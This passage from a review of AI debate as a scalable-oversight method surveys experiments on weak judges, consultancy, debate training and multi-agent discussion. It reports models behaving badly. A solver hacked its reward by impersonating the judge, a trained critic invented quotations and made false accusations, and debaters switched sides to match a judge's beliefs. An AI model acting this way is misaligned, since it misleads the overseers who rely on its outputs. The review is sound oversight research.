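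They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer, and let *p*_T be the probability the judge then gives that answer. Run it again with the model arguing for the false answer, and let *p*_F be the probability the judge gives the false one. The "agent score difference" is

log *p*_T − log *p*_F

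Suppose a consultant arguing for the true answer makes the judge 80% confident in it, and one arguing for a false answer makes the judge 60% confident in that. The difference in log probability is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logs. A judge who accepts any answer rated above 50% would accept both and be right only half the time, but the consultant would still do slightly better by being honest. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 100%, so the difference is zero. If lies were more convincing than the truth, the difference would be negative, and training the model on the judge's verdicts would teach it to lie.

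In a debate between identical models that write simultaneously, the two runs produce the same transcript, because copies of the model argue both sides in each run. If the judge gives the true answer 80% and the false one 20%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. This is the logarithm of the judge's odds on the true answer (four to one), so the new measure gives much the same information as the judge's accuracy for debate, though the two can differ a lot for consultancy.

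In Michael and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 consultants persuaded judges 74% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 13% when arguing for the wrong one. The difference between the natural logs of these rates, about 1.7, is a rough measure of how much consultancy rewards honesty. For GPT-4 debates, in which judges were right 78% of the time, the difference is about 1.3. So consultancy appears to reward honesty more than debate does, but only because GPT-4 lied badly. Human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, which lowers the difference to about 0.8 (assuming half of them had the right answer), while the figure for human debate is about 1.7. Consultancy is therefore not much use as a safeguard against a model that is getting better at lying.

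Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They gave some of the debaters a calculator that the judge didn't have, instead of hiding a text. They also replaced the logarithms, which can produce infinite scores, with a formula that simplifies to 2(*p*_T − *p*_F) and ranges from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters wrote simultaneously. An unaided judge, which in effect rewards the model for agreeing with the judge's existing view, scored 1.24. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

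After a debate, the judge assigned an average probability of about 85% to the true answer, slightly higher than the 81% or so without one. Debate did far better than consultancy, but the experiment was small. The researchers also produce the "dishonest" runs by instructing a model to defend a wrong answer, so the result is informative only if models that lie on instruction argue much like a model with its own reasons to lie.

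### When nobody has read the story

Debate can give a judge evidence from a text the judge hasn't read. In Khan and colleagues' study, people who had seen at most 900 words of argument and quotation answered questions about a story nearly as well as people who had read all of it, who score about 89% on questions of this kind. That would be useful when a supervisor needs to check a model's summary of a long contract or a large set of documents but has no time to read the originals.

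However, hiding a story from the judge is an artificial way to make the judge weaker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that it leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. Once shown the right sentence, the judge can usually understand what it means.

Khan and colleagues deliberately excluded questions with too little evidence to settle them. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous. Even so, in 26% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses that went beyond the text.

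Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is entirely a question of how to interpret evidence that the judge can also read. Debaters could quote real papers and forecasts, and software could confirm that the quotations were genuine, but neither debater would have a passage that settles the question. The forecasters in the 2023 project shared much of their material and still disagreed about what it implied. In the Rootclaim debate, both sides knew that the first confirmed case worked at the market, but they differed by a factor of thousands over how much this should count.

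The version of Khan and colleagues' experiment with arguments but no quotations is closer to this situation, and judges did worst in it. Even there, both debaters had read the story, and one was defending an answer that the text supported. In a debate about 2100, the side with the right answer has no such advantage, because it cannot confirm that its answer is right.

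## Does model debate help when there is no hidden evidence to reveal?

Debate has had more trouble improving on a judge who works alone when the judge already has all the evidence. Debaters can supply missing facts to a judge who hasn't read a story, but a judge marking a long solution to a mathematics problem already has everything needed to check it and may lack the skill or patience to find the mistake. People will often be in the second judge's position when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

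### Mixed results in 2024

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three of the collections, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The other six had no hidden text and covered school mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, popular misconceptions, general college subjects and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

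Debate beat consultancy whether or not there was a hidden text. The comparison with a judge answering alone was less favourable. On the written questions with nothing hidden, it depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
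| Gemini 1.5 Pro (the same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. For those two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all. Extra rounds didn't help, and neither did telling the judge to reason step by step before deciding. One possible explanation is that developers mostly train models to answer questions, so the models are not used to judging arguments.

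Debate looked better when the model could choose which answer to defend. On the written questions with nothing hidden, it chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. When the model argued alone as a consultant, judges almost always agreed with it, accepting wrong answers about as readily as right ones. When it faced an opponent, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones.

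A judge who rejects some answers can be less accurate than one who accepts them all and still be an improvement. Suppose 84% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 85% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct 81% of the time (0.84 × 0.85 + 0.16 × 0.60), compared with 84% for a judge who accepts everything. But because this judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, it gives the model an incentive to answer correctly, which a judge who always agrees does not.

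Models of that period were also bad at imitating a skilled liar. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who had never programmed judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project largely because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

### When a critic is worth hearing

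When an experimenter assigns the answers, one debater is always right, but in ordinary use both may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako allowed for this in experiments they reported in February 2026. Their debaters wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won one. Judges who saw only the solutions, without any arguments, did as well or better in nearly every condition. Debate failed worst on programming tasks where both copies of GPT-5-mini had got the answer wrong. The judge, GPT-5-nano, reached the correct verdict in 11% of these cases after a debate and in 62% after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

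They then changed the roles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which they wrote with Naman Goyal and released in May. One model proposes a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither version requires a model to defend an answer that the experimenter has picked.

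Plain accuracy can mislead here, because a judge who accepts everything looks good when most solutions are right. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, *FP* the number of times the judge wrongly gave it, and *FN* the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of solutions are right and the judge accepts them all, accuracy is 60.8%, but F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is only 0.378.

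In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems, which brought the total to eight combinations of task and models. The table gives macro-F1 for each, according to what the judge saw:

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
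| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

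Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight as successes for debate because it beat consultancy. A stricter comparison is with a judge who sees only the solution, and debate was ahead of that by about five points or more in only four of those five. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate looked better than consultancy mainly because the proposer's defence of its own solution misled the judge, while debate did no harm.

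Debate helped mostly by getting the judge to reject more wrong solutions. In the three combinations that benefited in the May experiments, it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. In training, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

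According to the May paper, a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, judges that benefited from debate worked through the problem themselves in at least 88% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. Neither condition was met in the two combinations that showed no benefit, so these experiments can't show which condition matters more.

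Even the better judges may not have been checking very carefully. On one measure, the judge in the larger Qwen pair scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of this gap. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting a more capable critic's claims without checking them, despite instructions to verify everything.

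That would be a serious weakness if the critic had a reason to mislead, but in this protocol it doesn't. One commenter called the protocol a "scaffolded grader", argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, and worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format isn't adversarial. In response to the concern about macro-F1, they reported plain accuracy, which rose significantly in the same five combinations, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

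Replies after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing, as in the experiments with hidden stories. In the combinations that benefited in May, judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Asking a good critic once seems enough for a single verdict.

### Training against a judge

A critic that helps a judge now may not help after the models have been through thousands of rounds of training against that judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a low-compute way to predict the effects of training. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The researchers then selected the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, as training would tend to do.

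Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions to programming problems less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. Selecting the critiques that most damaged the solution made almost no difference compared with using ordinary ones, even though the theory of debate relies on both sides trying to win. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a more competitive critic.

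Kenton and colleagues went on to train a model using debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind released in August 2026. A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train further. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

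When the solver trained without a critic, it clearly learned to hack its reward. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate training slowed this down and reached a slightly higher peak:

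| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers (2.11 ÷ 4.67 points, before rounding). The gain of about two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued in the debate runs. On a task without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy holds steady is very valuable.

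Other ways of making the judge's job easier failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one sped up reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy.

The success depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge was biased towards longer critiques. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words per critique prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach the players to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless researchers restrict them in some such way. A drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

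The critic didn't become honest, either. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question.

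In that weaker setting, letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. This is one of the few experiments where a later round clearly helped. The reply probably helped because the critic was now making false accusations, which the solver could correct. The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues had no incentive to make false accusations, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

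Some features of the comparison make the result less certain. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may account for some of the delay in reward hacking. Slower training doesn't easily explain the advantage of adding a rebuttal. The comparison also included only three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

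Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result from a similar experiment. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this hacking got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in that experiment could solve most of its easier problems at the outset, and that Wells and colleagues had weakened it by restricting its reasoning. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear why the judge stayed reliable in one experiment but not the other. Both experiments show that a solver can improve even while the critic behaves badly.

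A further test suggests the judge is part of the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using rewards based on the answer key, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

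### Judges who start out wrong

Judges seldom have strong feelings about a competition mathematics problem, but they may already hold a firm opinion on a public controversy. The debate then has to change the judge's mind if that opinion is wrong, but not if it is right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, and the judge could question them over three rounds. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, which also used GPT-4o.

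| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger in the mainstream group, but only because consultancy made that group less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant.

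The groups also started with nearly the same accuracy, perhaps partly because general attitudes are a poor guide to specific claims. For example, a person who firmly believes in masks could misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols.

Consultancy did harm because people often believed a wrong consultant. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Consultants arguing for the truth corrected 75% of the judges who started out wrong. Debate talked people out of a correct belief less often. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

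People remained overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence was only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a consultancy.

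The judges could read the claims, but the debaters also had reference sources to cite, so this wasn't purely a test without hidden evidence. Some of the benefit may have come from those sources. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

### 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues gave debaters no documents. Their questions, including the one about supersonic aircraft, concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They divided 507 people among five conditions.

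People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.028). People who talked to a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, effectively no change.

The debate group's 16-point gain is an uncertain estimate of the improvement, partly because the group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. With around 100 people in each condition, the margin of error on the group's final accuracy of 57.6% is about ten points, so the result doesn't establish that these judges ended up better than chance. Two other groups also read debates before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about ten points, which is probably a better estimate than 16.

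In another condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance but was close to the figure for people who answered the question they had read about. If this held up, it would be encouraging, because it would mean that readers learned something about the topic and didn't just pick the better speaker.

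Judges who were more confident were right more often. Among those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all the judges in that analysis. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though most verdicts would need that checking.

Model judges had mixed results. These are their scores when Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe:

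| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people who were guessing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made little difference to the other three large models.

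A model that sticks to a false belief it was instructed to hold may be resistant to evidence, or it may just be following its instructions. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. Rahman and colleagues found no general disadvantage for model judges on the COVID-19 claims. After a debate, plain GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as people, and it reached 78.5% when instructed to imitate a particular participant's background and beliefs.

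### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a jury could make up for the errors of a single judge. They used the verdicts of people who had read debates to work out how groups would have voted. With simple voting, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method with human judges.

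These figures come from a new calculation on the same people, and they count groups instead of individuals. A majority vote also exaggerates any change that crosses 50%. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and err independently, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Individual judges in this analysis were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. The formula gives 46% before and 66% after, very close to the results of weighted voting. So most of the improvement came from the debate, and the vote added about as much as it would if the judges' errors were independent. This is some evidence that the judges didn't share many blind spots on these questions, although the debaters weren't trying to find any.

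People didn't become more accurate by discussing the question with each other after the debate; their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When each person instead talked to two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Discussion often spread the right answer on the logic puzzles, because a person who has worked out which cards to turn over can prove it to the others. On a question about US aviation policy in the 1970s, everyone has read the same material, so someone who guesses correctly has no further evidence to show the group.

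Discussion among copies of the same model sometimes reduced accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and they did so more often when they were right. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, 25.8% of minority judges who started out believing the right answer abandoned it, while 17.7% of those who started out believing the wrong answer switched to the right one.

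Mixing different models reversed this pattern. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while panels of seven copies of Claude got slightly worse. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference by itself. These results fit the theoretical argument that a jury needs members who make different mistakes. If the models are identical, it seems safer to count their votes before they discuss the question.

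### Rhetoric and the judge

A jury is meant partly to protect against debaters who exploit human biases. Liu and colleagues, also in October 2026, measured how much a debater could gain by exploiting them. Each judge read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit and decided who was guilty. The judges had not read the story, and they earned a bonus for a correct answer. In most of the debates, either the right or the wrong side used manipulative rhetoric.

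The shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is about as large as the whole improvement from debate in the COVID-19 experiment. Two debaters who were equally good at such rhetoric might cancel each other out, but Liu and colleagues only gave it to one side at a time. Their experiment shows that rhetoric can distort a verdict, but it had no condition without a debate, so it can't show whether the judges would have done better alone.

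### Nearly every question had an answer key

The results look more orderly when they are arranged by what the debaters had to work with:

| Kind of question | Experiment | Effect of debate on the judge or solver |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable reasoning | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Small gain or none over the judge alone, with the most informative judges |
| Checkable reasoning | Elasky and colleagues | Better than seeing only the solution in about half the combinations |
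| Checkable reasoning | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Solver peaks at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, with less reward hacking |
| Facts on record, with sources for the debaters | Rahman and colleagues | People improve from 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Facts on record, with no sources | Carro and colleagues | People improve from 41.3% to 57.6%; models vary |
| Hidden evidence | Liu and colleagues | Rhetoric shifts verdicts by 8.6 points; no comparison with an unaided judge |
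| Evidence-poor | None of these | Unknown |

Every experiment in the table had an answer key, so the researchers could only use questions that somebody had already settled. Programming problems had tests, math problems had known final answers, and experts had checked the COVID-19 claims. Even in Carro and colleagues' study, where the debaters had no documents, one side defended something that was on record and that its model had probably learned in training.

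Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find subjective questions harder, because a persuasive or flattering argument is harder to tell from a sound one when there is no calculation to check. They hope to extend debate training to such tasks next. Carro and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of their own that used subjective questions, which have no correct answer to compare a verdict with.

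## How do model debaters differ from human ones?

AI models write much faster than people and have no reputation to protect, and both sides of a debate can be copies of the same model. When models are free to change their minds, they also tend to agree much sooner than people do. Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk barely changed their views over eight weeks of argument, but because of these differences, that result may not apply to debate between models.

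### Speed and skill

In 2023, judges did better with the university debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment than with GPT-4. Models have since overtaken people at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

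The human debaters raised support by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back to practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching made no significant difference, and the models stayed 4.1 points ahead.

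When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, the models produced 294 words a message in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how much the persuaders changed people's views.

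Persuasive debaters help a judge only if their skill helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong. Suppose a judge starts out giving the right answer a 50% chance, the honest debater multiplies the odds on it by six, and the dishonest one divides them by four. The judge ends at odds of six to four, or 60%. If training doubles both factors, to 12 and 8, the judge still ends at 60%. If it squares them, to 36 and 16, the judge reaches 69%. But if the dishonest debater gains more, and the factors become 12 and 16, the judge falls to 43%.

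The evidence is mixed on whether more persuasive debaters help judges find the truth. Khan and colleagues found that they made judges more accurate, but the debaters in that study could show verified quotations from a story. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

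Those conversations had no opponent to challenge a false claim, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. A debate judge also knows that both debaters are trying to win. This may help, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing an intention to persuade makes a chatbot less persuasive. But an opponent who has to answer 37 claims probably won't rebut them all, which is a good reason to limit the length of each turn, as several recent debate experiments do.

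### Nothing to defend

Wilf had money and his company's reputation at stake in the COVID debate, and Kahneman and Treisman each had a theory to protect. A model has no career to lose, and a researcher can make it argue for the other side a minute later.

Two models can debate a question repeatedly and swap sides, which helps separate the debaters' skill from how easy each side is to defend. This is impractical with people. Miller and Wilf, for example, could not have swapped sides and started again with equal conviction. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time when A argues "yes" and 60% of the time when A argues "no". A wins 65% of the debates overall, so it is the better debater. "Yes" wins 70% of the time when A argues for it and 40% when B does, or 55% on average, so it is only slightly easier to defend.

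Models may still argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on moral dilemmas and contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they reworded the question. Of 300 questions, 145 passed this test for all four models. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with a weaker model as judge.

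All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation may be that the judge and the debaters share many beliefs, so a debater arguing for its own belief is often defending what the judge already thinks. Across repeated debates in which both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended it.

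Another result fits this explanation. When a different model compared individual arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones *against* the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether any of this made the judge more accurate.

The models also often abandoned their beliefs when told that the judge disagreed with them. Before some debates, the researchers described such a judge and then let the model choose its side. Models rarely switched sides without this description. While human debaters may defend a wrong answer out of pride, a model may argue for whatever the judge believes in order to win. Assigning sides prevents models from choosing them this way.

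### Both sides expect to win

Models have no reputation to defend, but they are still overconfident about winning debates. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) describes 60 debates on policy motions among ten models, which privately stated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Since one side has to lose, the average should be 50%. It was 73% after the opening speeches and 83% at the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with at least 75% confidence.

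The models' confidence still rose when they debated identical copies of themselves, from 64% to 75%. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence rose to 57%. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points.

Human debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' opening estimates, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points compared with 8. A model's confidence is a poor signal for a judge because nearly all the models are confident.

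### Copies with the same blind spots

Two human opponents usually know different things, as Miller and Wilf did, whereas two copies of one model have the same knowledge and are likely to miss the same flaws. Assigning the copies opposite sides makes one of them attack a false claim, but that copy can't point out an error it doesn't detect.

The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on how often each is wrong and on how far their errors coincide:

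P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim 4% of the time. This rises to nearly 10% if the correlation is 0.36, and to 20% if the errors are identical.

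One remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this with 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), using simple classifiers that extracted each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing more accurate models matters more than pairing different families. This is less encouraging than Carro and colleagues' 2026 result that discussion helped a mixed panel of judges, though the two experiments measured different things.

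Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without an answer key. A tester could ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, the contradiction shows that they share an error. But if both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, their wrong answers are consistent, and the check misses the error.

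Prover-estimator debate needs evenly matched debaters. Two copies of one model are perfectly matched, but they are also the pair most likely to overlook the same mistake.

### Talking until they agree

Much of the research called "multi-agent debate" studies discussion, with no assigned sides and no judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote usually settles the result. Du and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 and, as *Minority Sentinel* (2026) recounts, found that it improved models' reasoning and factual accuracy.

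A later paper, *Debate or Vote* (2025), examined whether discussion or voting was responsible for the gains in accuracy. Bags of balls can illustrate how it represents discussion. Each of three models has a bag with seven "right" balls and three "wrong" ones. Each model draws a ball as its answer, puts it back, then adds a ball matching each of the other two models' answers. On average it adds 1.4 right balls and 0.6 wrong ones, so its bag is still 70% right. The models' answers become more alike, but no more accurate on average. A majority vote before any discussion would have been right 78% of the time.

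One account of model debate assumes that no model can recognise a good answer when it sees one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a theory in which discussion can beat voting if one answer fits the truth well enough to stand out. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains when the models' first answers included more correct proposals to build on, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can make models' criticisms favour the truth. Human groups solve logic puzzles under much the same conditions.

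Recent experiments mostly find small gains in accuracy and large gains in agreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss a question for three rounds, and compared this with having the same models reconsider their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's. Discussion was more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by about one percentage point for two of the models tested and by less for a third. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. In longer discussions, the three copies' answers were eventually equivalent to little more than one independent opinion.

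A model debater may decide to change its answer before it writes its explanation for the change. Batra and colleagues made one model answer immediately after it had read the other debaters' messages, before it had written any reasoning. Of the answers that were going to change, 65% had already changed by then, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone.

Agreement came even faster in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), where seven models from different providers judged whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after seeing each other's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces with usable verdicts throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the changed verdicts, 96.3% followed the majority. Before the discussion, at least one model had dissented from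 about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

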